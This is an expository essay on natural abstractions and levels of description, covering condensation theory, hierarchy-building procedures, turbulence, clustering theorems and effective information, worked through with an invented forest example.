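H again measures uncertainty in bits. Each term counts only what a latent adds to the latents above it. This is fair because a clerk who fetches the fluid mechanics notebook always fetches the differential equations notebook too, so the fluid mechanics notebook can be written for a reader who has both.

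The score can't be lower than H(A), the number of bits in the answers. The latents that overlap A are enough to work out the answers, so together they contain at least H(A) bits. The score is the sum of the bits in each of these latents, minus those it shares with the latents above it. Any other overlap can only make this sum larger than the true total.

Eisenstat calls an arrangement a perfect condensation when its score equals H(A) for every possible set A.

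### Scoring the forest

The given variables are the six cards from one valley. A layered model has a four-bit climate latent shared by all six cards, a three-bit soil latent for each of the two stands, and a five-bit latent for each of the six trees. Answering a question about one tree requires the climate, the stand's soil and the tree's own traits, which is 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 bits. The tree's card has 12 bits, so no model can use fewer.

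A single latent that holds the climate and both soils has ten bits and works for all six cards. Answering a question about one tree then requires reading 10 + 5 = 15 bits, because the agent also has to read about the other stand's soil. The table compares these two models with two simpler ones.

| Model | One tree | Two trees, same stand | One tree from each stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered: climate, soils, trees | 12 | 17 | 20 |
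| One ten-bit latent, plus trees | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Climate, plus eight bits per tree | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| A full card for each tree | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Lowest possible score | 12 | 17 | 20 |

Only the layered model reaches the lowest possible score in every column. It does equally well on every other set of trees, so it is a perfect condensation. Under the theory, we therefore keep both the stand and the valley and record which trees each one concerns.

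The table also shows how much this result depends on the questions the agent asks. An agent that only asked about one tree from each stand could use any of the first three models. If it only asked about one tree at a time, it would do as well with a pile of full cards and would have no reason to form a concept of soil or climate.

Demski sees this as a weakness, because the results depend on guests asking several questions at once, and he finds that assumption hard to justify except by the results it gives. He suggests counting storage as well as retrieval, which works in the invented forest. For both valleys together, the layered model stores 80 bits, while full cards for all twelve trees take 144. The ten-bit latents also store 80 bits but retrieve 15 for a question about one tree, while the climate-only model retrieves 12 but stores 104. Only the layered model minimises both storage and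 retrieval, even if nobody ever asks about two trees together.

### What the agreement theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same given variables, with the same probabilities. For any label S, take Alice's latent labeled S together with all her latents whose labels contain S. By Eisenstat's theorem, this bundle determines Bob's bundle for S, and his determines hers.

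The theorem matches bundles of latents, not individual latents. If Alice and Bob both model the valley, they must agree about the four climate bits, because no latent is above them, and about the seven bits of climate and soil for each stand. But they can describe the soil differently. Alice might record how wet it is, and Bob might record how wet it is compared with what is usual in that climate. Alice can't tell from Bob's note "drier than usual" how wet the soil is until she knows the climate. Both models are perfect condensations, since Bob's note, like Alice's, adds three bits to the climate latent.

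A perfect condensation must meet two conditions, which resemble redundancy and mediation applied at every level at once. First, it must be possible to infer each latent from any one of the given variables it serves, as one can infer the soil of a whole stand from a single card. Second, the latents must depend on one another only through the latents above them, as the soils of two stands would if both depended on the climate.

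Data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Eisenstat also proved an approximate version. When a condensation is imperfect, some of the information in one of Alice's latents may be in a neighbouring latent in Bob's model. The approximate theorem therefore allows a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents to replace the bundle, and bounds the remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent.

A published example uses noisier data, with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. Clusters in the same group have fairly close centres. All four clusters have the same shape, which can be round or stretched along either diagonal. The layered model has a latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre, and one for the shape, which applies to all 36 points.

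The example compares this layered model with two others. One is a neural network that turns a single list of random numbers into all 36 points. It scores well only on a question about all of them, because answering a question about fewer points still requires the whole list. The other produces the points one at a time, with each depending on all the earlier ones, so answering a question about the last point requires all the points before it. The layered model scores far better on most questions.

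It is not perfect, however, because one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre. The gap between its score and the minimum is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the points in question. Condensation therefore works best when a few observations can determine each latent, which is easy in the invented forest and harder in a real one.

### Recovering natural latents from a condensation

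Several theorems connect condensation with natural latents, and they explain the changing answers for the forester's cards. For any subset of the given variables in an approximate condensation, the latents that serve more than one variable in the subset together form an approximate natural latent over it. This latent is natural in the weaker sense that it can be recovered with any one of the subset's variables left out. For the six cards from one valley, it is the ten bits of climate and soil.

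An ordinary natural latent, which each variable reveals alone, exists only if approximately no information is shared by some of the chosen variables but not all of them. The natural latent then consists of all the latents that apply to the whole subset. The three cards from one stand meet this condition, and their natural latent has seven bits. A pair with one card from each stand also meets it, and its natural latent has four bits. All six cards together fail, because each stand's soil concerns only half of them.

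Conversely, any natural latent gives a simple two-layer condensation, in which all the variables share the natural latent and each variable also has its own latent. If the natural latent is only approximate, its mediation and redundancy errors add up in the condensation's score. The agreement theorem then implies, as a special case, that two natural latents over the same variables determine each other.

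A single condensation therefore contains many natural latents, at different levels, for different choices of variables. An agent with the layered model of the forest can work out which latent applies to any set of trees.

### Levels without a gap between them

In the invented forest, a stand has three trees and a valley has six, so the two levels are easy to tell apart. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems by Eisenstat, discusses what happens when levels are closer together. He describes a condition called almost perfect condensation, under which any large enough sample of the variables that a latent serves should be enough to recover it. If the latents of two agents, Alice and Bob, are also well separated, meaning that the sets of variables they serve differ by enough, then each of Alice's latents should correspond to exactly one of Bob's. Without separation,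 a small set of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's. Eisenstat says that such theorems can be proved, but he describes them only informally.

One example is a picture of a tree. A large-scale latent records the tree's approximate position and orientation, and smaller latents fill in the shapes of its branches. The agent needs to sample enough of the picture to learn about the whole tree, but the sample should not have to include any particular branch, or that branch's details might become part of the concept of the tree. If the tree is much larger than its branches, the agent can skip one branch and still see the overall shape. If the sizes are close, no sample size satisfies both requirements.

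He also gives an example in which every scale has structure. A gambler wins or loses a fixed amount at each toss of a coin, and the given variables are the running totals after each toss. Alice summarises the record by noting the total near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Once she knows the total at one moment, earlier totals don't help her predict later ones. Bob does the same but cuts the record in slightly different places. Their models are equally good, and no latent in Alice's corresponds exactly to one in Bob's, but Bob can estimate any of her totals fairly confidently from a few of his.

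Physicists face a similar problem with the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Near a critical temperature, its large regions of aligned atoms contain smaller islands with the same kinds of shapes, which contain smaller islands still. Physicists summarise the model with coarse-grained variables, which can be defined in more than one way. Eisenstat wants to know what his theorem implies about two such definitions, and whether a few-to-one match is the best anyone can prove.

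In these cases, Alice and Bob disagree about where each level begins, but they can still translate the whole stack of levels into each other's terms. In the forest example, this suggests that agents should agree most easily about levels separated by a clear gap in scale, such as cells and trees, and less easily about where a small stand ends and a large one begins.

### Ruthenis's procedure for building a hierarchy

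Eisenstat's theory says what a good hierarchy looks like, but not how to build one. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposed a procedure in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025). It starts with a set of variables and separates out whatever they share:

1. List every subset of the variables.
2. For each subset, define a new variable that holds all the information that every member of the subset carries.
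3. If one subset contains another, remove from the smaller subset's variable everything that the larger subset's variable holds.
4. Delete any variable that is now empty.
5. Place each remaining variable below those whose subsets contain its own.

For the six cards from one valley, the procedure produces the layered model. The variable for the whole valley holds the four climate bits. The variable for one stand starts with seven bits and keeps three after the climate bits are removed. The variable for a pair of trees in that stand ends up empty, because it starts with the same seven bits that the stand's variable started with.

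Ruthenis calls the leftover pieces abstraction factors and says that they may mean little alone. In a toy shop's catalogue, for example, the factor between "product" and "toy" holds whatever turns an unspecified product into a toy, which doesn't describe anything by itself. He recovers a usable concept by adding back all the information from the factors above it. The concept of a particular stand would then be all seven bits of climate and soil, rather than just the three soil bits. The guarantee in the agreement theorem is similar, since it also covers a latent only together with everything above it.

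The procedure allows some parts of the world to have more levels than others, which Ruthenis calls uneven stacking. Earth, for example, has levels for cells, organisms, populations, societies and civilisation that Mars lacks. In the invented forest, a single tree on a cliff, with no stand around it, would have the four climate bits above its own eight bits and no soil level in between.

An agent therefore can't move up through the levels by raising a single error tolerance. "Level three" would be a stand of trees in one part of the forest and a whole valley in another. The useful unit is the set of levels above a particular thing, and that set varies from thing to thing.

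The hierarchy can also have separate branches. Ruthenis gives the example of six people in a city. Three work for a company and three belong to a political movement, with one person doing both and another doing neither. The company and the movement are both levels above the person who does both, but neither is above the other. A machine can appear in the hierarchy twice, as a system of interacting modules and as a collection of gears and pulleys that resemble those elsewhere. One larger structure can therefore contain both a part-whole hierarchy and a kind hierarchy for the same machine, as well as cross-cutting descriptions such as a tree's age and species.

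The procedure is impractical as it stands because the number of subsets doubles with every new variable. The 36 points in the clustering example already have about 69 billion subsets. Ruthenis accepts that any real version would need shortcuts for choosing which groupings to try.

### The dog and its atoms

So far, any single card has been enough to identify its stand. Ruthenis points out that ordinary objects don't work this way. Nobody can tell from one atom that it belongs to a dog, so being a dog isn't a natural latent over the dog's atoms.

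An observer also doesn't need to examine all the atoms. The head, a paw, or a strand of DNA would be enough, so no particular part is essential. No fixed number of atoms is required either, because an observer needs far fewer from a small region that contains a DNA strand than from all over the body.

His solution uses synergistic information, which a set of variables carries jointly but no smaller part of the set reveals. In the standard example, a third variable records whether two fair coins match. Either coin alone gives no information about whether they match, but both together determine it. Ruthenis also describes a 100-by-100 grid in which eight adjacent squares are lit in every picture. Any one square reveals almost nothing about the shape the lit squares form, but the whole grid shows it.

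He therefore starts by defining, for each subset of the variables, a new variable that holds the subset's synergistic information. He then runs the same procedure for removing shared information on the new and original variables together.

On this account, the features that reveal a dog include its DNA, the shape of its skull, the sounds it makes and the way it thinks. Each feature depends on many atoms jointly, and each reveals the kind of animal. Being a dog is then a natural latent over the features, not over the atoms. In another of his examples, many computer programs can carry out the same function, but no single instruction reveals that function because it depends on all the instructions being in the right places.

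DNA has the same problem one level down, since a single atom doesn't reveal that it belongs to a dog's DNA either. Ruthenis answers that whether one part is enough depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who sees a dog's head can conclude that the whole thing is a dog only if they already know that it is an ordinary animal. Otherwise it might be a statue, or a creature that a laboratory assembled from several species. Learning that it is an ordinary animal connects the head, DNA and bark, so each reveals the others. The same reasoning applies to a strand of DNA and its pieces.

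This seems right about dogs. It means that the observer's background assumptions, as well as the choice of variables, influence which level has a natural latent. For example, a customs officer who might come across a stuffed dog has to check more than a vet does.

The proposal's weak point is that its hierarchy seems to count some information twice. Two coin flips carry two bits, but listing both results and whether they match takes three. The hierarchy is therefore no longer the shortest description, as it was meant to be. Ruthenis suggests that this may not be double counting if the rules connecting the variables are also part of what must be described, and he says that the idea is recent and may be flawed.

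One commenter on *Part 1* suggested ignoring synergistic information, as condensation does, and accepting a less exact result, but Ruthenis replied that synergy is too important a feature of reality to leave out. Another suggested defining being a dog as whatever every sufficiently informative set of atoms reveals, without a separate kind of variable for synergy. Ruthenis developed this into a version he thought more correct than his own, in which a higher-level latent contains the information that several large chunks share but no smaller chunk reveals. An agent using this version still has to find the right chunks.

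### When questions decide the hierarchy

Synergy is also a problem for condensation. Demski notes that some sets of variables have no perfect condensation, not even an approximate one. The simplest case is the two coins and the variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so a model that uses the fewest possible bits to answer every question about one or two of them can't have any shared latents. It must store three separate bits, and it then needs all three to answer a question about all three variables, when two would be enough.

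Another model keeps only the two coins and computes whether they match. It needs two bits to answer a question about both coins and the match, but it also needs two bits, instead of one, to answer a question about the match alone. An agent that mostly wants to know whether the coins match should keep the three separate bits, and one that usually asks about everything should keep only the coins.

Under perfect condensation, one arrangement of latents is best for every question, so it doesn't matter how often an agent asks each one. Without it, the best choice of latents can depend on these frequencies. An agent's goals can then influence how it should organise the answers as well as which variables it asks about. It is unclear how often this happens outside toy examples, and Eisenstat says that the theory needs less artificial examples.

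There is some independent evidence that a learner can recover a hierarchy from data without being told its levels. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats concepts as discrete hidden causes at several levels of abstraction, such as a dog's breed and the shape of its eyes. It gives conditions under which a learner can identify these causes and the connections between them from unlabelled data such as images, and supports the theory with experiments on synthetic data. The paper does not show that images of forests or dogs meet these conditions, and the learner still begins with a particular set of measurements.

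### Who chooses the given variables

Condensation, like the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, takes its variables as given, and the latents it finds depend on that choice. In the forest example, suppose a forester has only the three cards from one stand. The perfect condensation of those cards has one shared latent of seven bits, and the forester cannot separate climate from soil using those cards alone. A surveyor who has one card from each stand in the valley finds a shared latent of four bits and eight further bits for each tree, which combine soil and individual traits.

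Both condensations are perfect, and neither has the stand's soil as a separate concept. The agreement theorem doesn't imply that the two people's condensations should match, because their given variables are different. If they pooled their cards, the climate would separate from the soil of the forester's stand, but the soil of the other stand would stay mixed with its one tree's traits until somebody filled in a second card there.

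Demski prefers to regard given variables as questions that interest the agent rather than as observations. He reports that Eisenstat avoided the word "observable" because splitting observations into variables already imposes a way of thinking about them. Given variables can also be concepts that the agent already has, so two agents who share some basic concepts may be able to build matching concepts on top of them.

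Demski and Eisenstat interpret the result differently. According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming that. Demski replies that the mathematics doesn't reflect Eisenstat's view, since under its conditions there is a correct set of latents, apart from differences in notation. Demski is right once there is a list of questions, but the theory doesn't say which questions belong on the list, and that leaves plenty of room for Eisenstat's view.

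The merchant's and the pathologist's goals would affect which questions are on their lists. If the merchant never asks about leaf cells, no latent in the merchant's condensation has to describe them. They could combine their lists, and a perfect condensation of the longer list, if one exists, would keep both of their levels and show how the two are related. But condensation counts only what an agent retrieves. It ignores the agent's computing and the extra storage a longer list requires, so another thousand questions would add nothing to the count until somebody asks one. Real agents have limited computing and storage, so they have to leave most of the possible questions off their lists.

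## Whether the available levels form a discrete set

The merchant and the pathologist can ask different questions and still understand each other, provided the levels they choose from are few and clearly separated. The shared-set reply therefore depends on Wentworth's discreteness claim, that an environment has a separated set of natural abstractions rather than a continuum.

Digital signals rely on the same principle. If a wire carries only 0 volts or 5 volts, a receiver who measures 4.8 can conclude that the sender meant 5. If every voltage means something different, the receiver can't correct the 4.8, and each further relay adds its own error.

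Someone who learns a concept from another person's examples is in the receiver's position. If a forest contains trees and whole stands, with no useful grouping in between, the learner needs only a rough idea of what the speaker means to pick the right one. But if every grouping from three trees to three thousand worked equally well, the learner would choose a grouping close to the speaker's but not identical, and the same would happen with every other concept. The two would agree about most cases, so they might not notice the difference until, for example, a contractor who had promised to spare "the stand by the river" cut down outer trees that the other person considered part of it.

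Levels can be more or less separated. The discreteness claim requires the gap between neighbouring levels to be wider than the uncertainty that remains after a few examples, so it can hold in only some parts of the world.

### Levels as peaks of regularity

The classic argument that there are gaps between nature's levels comes from the philosopher of science William Wimsatt, whose *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) describes levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". On a graph of how regularly objects behave against their size, with size on a logarithmic scale, atoms form one peak and molecules another. An arbitrary lump of matter of intermediate size falls in a trough because few regularities describe it.

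Peaks form because size largely determines which forces matter. A bacterium and a speck of dust have little in common except their similar size and mass, but both jiggle in water as molecules strike them. Things of similar size also interact mostly with one another, so a theory about them can be simple. Mass matters too, because a black hole the size of a bacterium would be too heavy to jiggle noticeably.

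Wimsatt argues that these levels are not a convention. If they were, the neatest rule would be to go up one level whenever two similar things join. An embryo follows this rule for its first few cell divisions. Then its cells specialise and stop dividing in step, and some types die and need constant replacement, so the cell counts of large organisms are no closer to a power of two than chance would produce. This shows that nature doesn't fit just any convention, but not how sharp the real levels are.

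He rules out a world with no peaks with an argument from the economist Herbert Simon. Simon imagined two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand pieces and are often interrupted. One builds each watch in a single run, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds units of ten pieces that hold together. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 at each piece, the first completes about 4 watches in every 100,000 attempts, while the second completes about 90% of his units. Complicated things that evolve are therefore likely to consist of stable parts, which themselves consist of stable parts. The argument is convincing for organisms, but it doesn't apply to things like weather, which aren't assembled piece by piece.

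Even for organisms, Wimsatt expects the peaks to blur. Living things evolve to exploit regularities at whatever levels they can reach, so their behaviour becomes part of what others adapt to. But prey also evolve to be unpredictable to predators, and any organism may use clues from much smaller or larger scales. In his sketch of our world, the peaks are sharp for atoms and molecules, then broaden and merge at the sizes of organisms and societies. He thinks well-defined objects may reappear at astronomical sizes. The sketch is a conjecture without measured values. If it is right, the claim that levels are discrete is safest for the chemist's description of the forest and weakest for the ecologist's.

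Wimsatt also describes what happens between peaks. Through a microscope, a jiggling speck seems to move in short straight lines with sudden turns. Each turn comes from a cluster of molecular collisions, and where one cluster ends and the next begins depends on the magnification, the light and the observer's eyesight. An organism with different eyes could divide the same path differently. Both observers would be right, and neither would have a reason to adopt the other's divisions.

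### The gap between molecules and flow

The motion of molecules and the flow of air are one of the clearest examples in physics of well-separated scales. Measuring the density of air at a point requires averaging over a small box. At ordinary pressure, a cube 10 nanometres across holds about 25 molecules, so its density fluctuates by about 20%. A cube one micrometre across holds about 25 million, and its density fluctuates by about 0.02%. A box several metres across may be too large, because it can include both warm air over a clearing and cool air under the trees.

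Between these limits, the size of the box hardly matters. Averaging over a one-micrometre box or a hundred-micrometre box gives almost the same density and temperature. Each molecule collides several billion times a second, so a tiny region of air settles to a local temperature long before the surrounding flow changes. Engineers can therefore calculate how air moves from its density, velocity and temperature, without following any molecules.

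The summary stays nearly constant while the observer's choice of scale varies by a factor of a hundred or more, so observers don't need to coordinate their choices. Anyone can check the discreteness claim in this form.

### Levels that belong to one mechanism

Wimsatt's graph puts everything of a given size on one scale, as if the world came in layers. The philosopher Carl Craver defends levels but rejects layers. On his account, one thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a working part of the other, meaning that it contributes to something the whole does. When a tree draws water up from the soil, its leaves are working parts of that process, and the cells that open and close the pores in each leaf are working parts of the leaf. The process, the leaf and the pore cell are therefore at different levels of one mechanism. The question of whether a pore cell is at a higher or lower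 level than a mushroom has no answer unless both contribute to some larger process.

In *Defending Levels* (2022), Craver argues that people use "level" for several different things, each with its own standard for what counts as being at the same level. He separates the levels that explain a phenomenon from Feynman levels, his term for clusters of scientific activity around things of a particular size, and suggests that Feynman levels may be the one kind without a useful role in science. *Levels of Organization* reports that many philosophers also doubt that levels form worldwide layers. A microchip, a human brain, a neutron star and a glacier don't fit easily into one hierarchy, and it makes little sense to compare the level of a brain with the level of a glacier.

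Local levels fit the uneven stacking in Ruthenis's hierarchies, and the shared-set reply can still hold if levels are local. Each mechanism could have its own short list of clearly separated levels, even if the lists don't line up from one mechanism to another. Two agents who study the same mechanism would still choose from the same list.

The difficulty is that someone has to say which mechanism they are studying. An engineer studying why a tree stands up will count its heartwood as a working part, but a physiologist studying how the tree lifts water won't, because heartwood no longer carries any. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* raises this problem for Craver's view that a thing's function depends on the perspective from which someone studies it. Since function determines what counts as a part, that view would make the levels of a mechanism depend on perspective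 too. In *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, Dewhurst and Isaac (2021) find realism about local hierarchies plausible, but argue that its limits expose a deep tension in how mechanistic explanations work.

So the levels could be fully discrete once an agent has chosen a phenomenon, while the agent's interests determine which phenomenon it chooses. Goals would then have much of the influence that the shared-set reply was meant to limit.

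### Turbulence

Wind in a forest is turbulent, meaning that large eddies break up into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still. The size of the smallest eddies depends on the speed U of the largest eddies, their size L, and the air's viscosity ν, which measures its internal friction. Physicists combine these three quantities into the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν. The following argument goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's work in 1941.

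1. The large eddies pass on energy at a rate of roughly ε = U³/L for each kilogram of air.
2. The smaller eddies hand this energy down at the same rate until friction turns it into heat.
3. Only ε and ν matter at that point, and the only length they can form is η = (ν³/ε)^(1/4).
4. Substituting for ε gives L/η = (UL/ν)^(3/4) = Re^(3/4).

In a wind of 5 metres per second among trees 30 metres tall, the Reynolds number is about ten million, so the largest eddies are about 180,000 times wider than the smallest, which are about a sixth of a millimetre across.

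Between these two sizes, no length is special. If an observer describes the wind by its average velocity in boxes of a certain width, the description leaves out the energy of the motions inside each box. Kolmogorov's theory implies that this energy grows as the width to the power 2/3. Doubling the width therefore increases the omitted energy by about 59%, whether the box goes from one centimetre to two or from one metre to two. Density came out the same over a wide range of box widths, but the wind's average velocity has no such range between these two sizes. Two observers using slightly different widths will get slightly different descriptions, and neither will have a reason to adopt the other's width.

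Turbulence does have natural levels at the ends of its range of scales. Friction smooths the flow at scales below the smallest eddies, and molecules are far smaller still. The claim that levels are discrete therefore fails only between the largest and smallest eddies, but in the forest that range includes every size of gust that could sway a branch or carry a seed.

### Critical points

Eisenstat's example of a magnet near its critical temperature has the same feature. At most temperatures, the correlation between two atoms' alignments falls with distance over a typical length, roughly the size of the magnet's aligned patches. Regions much larger than this length are nearly independent of each other, so the length is a natural size for a coarse description.

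As the temperature approaches the critical value, the correlation length grows without limit. At the critical point, the correlation falls as a power of the distance rather than exponentially. In the two-dimensional Ising model, doubling the distance multiplies the correlation by about 0.84 at all distances much larger than the spacing between atoms. A physicist dividing the magnet into patches therefore has no reason to prefer one patch size to another.

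Someone who thinks the levels are discrete can treat the magnet as an exception, since the temperature has to be almost exactly right. Turbulence is harder to dismiss because it occurs in most rivers and winds.

A better defence is that a simple rule relates the scales in both cases. Two agents who both know Kolmogorov's law may differ only in the width of their boxes. If they state their widths and the boxes line up, the agent with smaller boxes can average them to reproduce the other's description. Nobody can recover the small eddies from the large averages, but the agents know how they differ, and a single number describes the difference. The problem is harder when neither agent knows there is a width to state, which is more likely with everyday concepts than with measurements of wind.

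### Ecology

The ecologist Simon Levin argued in 1992 that there is no single correct scale at which to describe a population or an ecosystem. Each species experiences its surroundings over its own range of distances and times, and different processes can explain the same pattern at different scales. In his example of Antarctic krill, the movement of water largely determines where the krill are over large areas, but their own swarming explains more over short distances. Levin didn't think all scales were equally good, and he wanted ecologists to study how patterns change from one scale to another.

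On its own, this isn't evidence against the discreteness claim, which allows many correct levels as long as they are separated. Krill even seem to have two separate levels, a larger one that belongs to oceanography and a smaller one that belongs to animal behaviour. But a beetle, an owl and an oak each respond to the forest over different distances, and a forest contains thousands of species. Even if each species had one sharply defined scale, the scales could lie so close together that an observer couldn't tell neighbouring ones apart. The levels available to the ecologist might then be discrete in principle but continuous for anyone who had to learn a concept from a few examples.

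### Kleinberg's theorem

Clustering is the task of sorting items into groups using only the distances between them, so it asks in a simpler setting whether data can determine a level. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers methods that return a single partition, and proves that no such method meets three conditions:

- Scale invariance: measuring every distance in different units leaves the groups unchanged.
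- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

The eight points 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111 on a line show why the conditions conflict. They look like four pairs, and also like two groups of four.

Suppose a method returns four pairs whenever partners are 1 unit apart and all other distances are 5. In the eight points, the same partners are 1 unit apart and every other distance is at least 9. The only change from the first case is that the distances between pairs are larger, so consistency requires the method to return the same four pairs.

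Suppose the method also returns two groups of four whenever members of a group are 1 unit apart and all other distances are 5. By scale invariance, it must do the same when these distances are 11 and 55. In the eight points, distances within each group of four are at most 11 and distances between the groups are at least 89, so consistency requires the method to return two groups of four. This contradicts the different partition required earlier, because the method can return only one partition of the eight points.

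A method could avoid this particular conflict by treating one of the two simple cases differently, but the same contradiction would arise with other distances. Richness guarantees that some distances produce the four pairs and others produce the two groups of four. Whatever those distances are, eight points will produce the contradiction if the points in each pair are close enough together and the two groups of four are far enough apart.

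### Returning the whole tree

In *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) considered clustering methods that return a tree of nested partitions instead of a single partition. Kleinberg had proved that no method returning a single partition can satisfy all of his conditions. Carlsson and Mémoli proved that, under similar conditions, exactly one method returning a tree exists.

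The tree assigns a partition to every distance threshold, and larger thresholds give coarser partitions, as *Statistical Properties of the Single Linkage Hierarchical Clustering Estimator* (2015) sets out formally. The unique method, called single linkage, puts two points in the same group if one can be reached from the other by steps between points that are no longer than the threshold. The eight points form pairs at a threshold of 1, groups of four at 9, and a single group at 89. The tree therefore contains both answers, whereas a single partition could give only one.

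The eight points 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127 have gaps that double each time. Single linkage joins 0 and 1 at a threshold of 1, adds 3 at a threshold of 2 and 7 at a threshold of 4, and continues one point at a time until it adds 127 at a threshold of 64. The table gives the number of groups at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Points 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Points with doubling gaps |
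|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |

Two observers who choose thresholds of 1.5 and 5 get the same groups from the first set of points but disagree about where 3 and 7 belong in the second. Each partition of the second set lasts until the threshold doubles, so none lasts proportionally longer than the others, and no level stands out.

The two sets also differ in how isolated their groups are. In the first set, every pair is 1 unit wide and its nearest outsider is 9 units away. Each group of four is 11 wide and its nearest outsider is 89 away. In the second set, the group 0, 1, 3, 7 is 7 wide and the next point is only 8 away. A rule that accepts a group only if the nearest outsider is at least three times as far away as the group is wide would find all six groups in the first set and none in the second.

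Isolation also matters for agreement. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) consider methods that return only the nested groups, without the thresholds at which they merge. They adapt Kleinberg's conditions more directly than Carlsson and Mémoli did, and also require that relabelling the points does not change the result. They find that uncountably many methods meet these conditions. Some produce a finer version of another's tree, but others contradict each other, and no method refines all the rest.

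However, every qualifying method finds the groups that are sufficiently well separated, though the required separation depends on the method. Any finite collection of qualifying methods therefore has a common core of such groups. Kleinberg's theorem thus does not rule out a tree of nested groups, but the conditions alone guarantee agreement between methods only where the gaps between groups are wide.

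### How far the parallel goes

The theorem gives an agent choosing a level of description a reason not to look for the one right level. The eight points have a clear structure, and the contradiction arises only because the method has to report a single level of it. Condensation avoids this problem by keeping a latent for every level. Kuroda and colleagues' result is also close to what the discreteness claim needs. Agents with different methods would share the concepts that have wide gaps around them, such as a tree, but could differ about those that don't, such as a small stand of trees.

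But the theorem doesn't show that the world leaves the choice of a single level open, because someone can reject one of its conditions. Consistency is the most disputed condition, because shrinking the distances within a group can create tight subgroups, which consistency requires the method to ignore.

Getting a tree from a clustering method doesn't show that the levels are discrete either. Single linkage returns a tree for both the doubling points and the others, and any finite set of points has a finite number of merges. The two cases differ in the spacing of the merges, which depends on the data and not on the method. It is therefore easier to show that agents can share a hierarchy than to show that its levels are far apart.

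Clustering also starts from distances that someone has supplied. A forester who compares trees by species will get a different hierarchy of groups from one who compares them by age. A single hierarchy can't include both groupings, because its groups must be nested and these cut across each other. The choice of distances plays the same role as the choice of X₁ and X₂ does for natural latents.

Natural latents, unlike clustering, provide a test of whether a grouping forms its own level. Suppose the eight points are oaks along a path. The first four grow on clay and the last four on sand, and apart from the effect of soil, trees in the same pair are no more alike than trees in different pairs. Single linkage still reports four pairs, because it uses only the distances. But once an observer knows the soil, the two trees in a pair share no further information, so the pairs have no latent of their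 own. A hierarchy of shared information can therefore have fewer levels, and wider gaps between them, than the distances suggest.

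## Measures meant to single out a best level without a goal

Wide gaps between levels would help the merchant and the pathologist understand each other, but wouldn't determine which level either should use. Wimsatt's graph of regularity can have several peaks, and the argument that goals determine the level assumes that nothing in the world ranks them. That assumption would be false if a measure could score every description of a system and rank one highest for reasons that applied to every observer.

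Researchers who study emergence, the way large-scale patterns arise from small parts, have tried to build measures that single out a best level of description without reference to a goal. They start from the rules by which a system moves from one state to the next and compare different ways of grouping its states.

### Effective information

The best-known measure belongs to a theory called causal emergence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that a coarse description can be more informative about causes and effects than a complete fine one. He imagines an experimenter who sets a system to a random state, with every state equally likely, and watches which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the result reveals about the intervention:

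EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

C is the state the experimenter sets, E is the state that follows, and H is uncertainty in bits, as before. The measure is high when each state reliably leads to a different successor, and low when the successors are random or many states lead to the same one.

One of Hoel's examples has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. State 4 never changes. The calculation at the fine level has three steps:

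1. The experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time. All four successors are then equally likely, so H(E) is 2 bits.
2. After setting state 1, 2 or 3, the experimenter is unsure which of three states will follow, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. After setting state 4 there is none. The average is 1.19 bits.
3. Effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives a two-state description in which each state always leads to itself. The experimenter sets each state half the time and always knows which state will follow, so effective information is 1 bit. Merging only two of the three random states gives 0.92 bits. Out of all possible groupings, Hoel's theory selects the one with the highest effective information, which here is the two-state description.

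He explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy communication line. A sender with four symbols could transmit 2 bits at a time, but the line scrambles three of them. A sender who treats those three as one symbol transmits only 1 bit at a time, but without errors. Effective information is a description's size (log₂ of its number of states) times its effectiveness, which runs from 0 to 1. In the example, merging the three symbols cuts the size from 2 to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

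Hoel hopes neuroscientists can measure effective information in larger and larger groups of neurons to settle whether brain circuits work at the scale of single neurons or of groups. The measure may track a real biological difference, since *Emergence* (2025), a review, reports that multicellular organisms generally show more causal emergence than single-celled ones. But a measure can be useful for comparing two organisms without showing which level of either is best.

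### Where the extra information comes from

The experimenter in Hoel's example runs a different experiment at each level. State 4 comes up in a quarter of the trials at the fine level and half of them at the coarse level. The table shows what happens if both descriptions have to use the same experiment, with the remaining trials split equally among states 1, 2 and 3.

| How often the experimenter sets state 4 | Four states | Two states |
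|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The descriptions tie in both rows. The coarse one scores higher only if we compare its bottom-row score with the fine one's top-row score. In any system, once the experiment is fixed, grouping the causes and effects can't add information about how they are connected, so a coarse description can at best tie.

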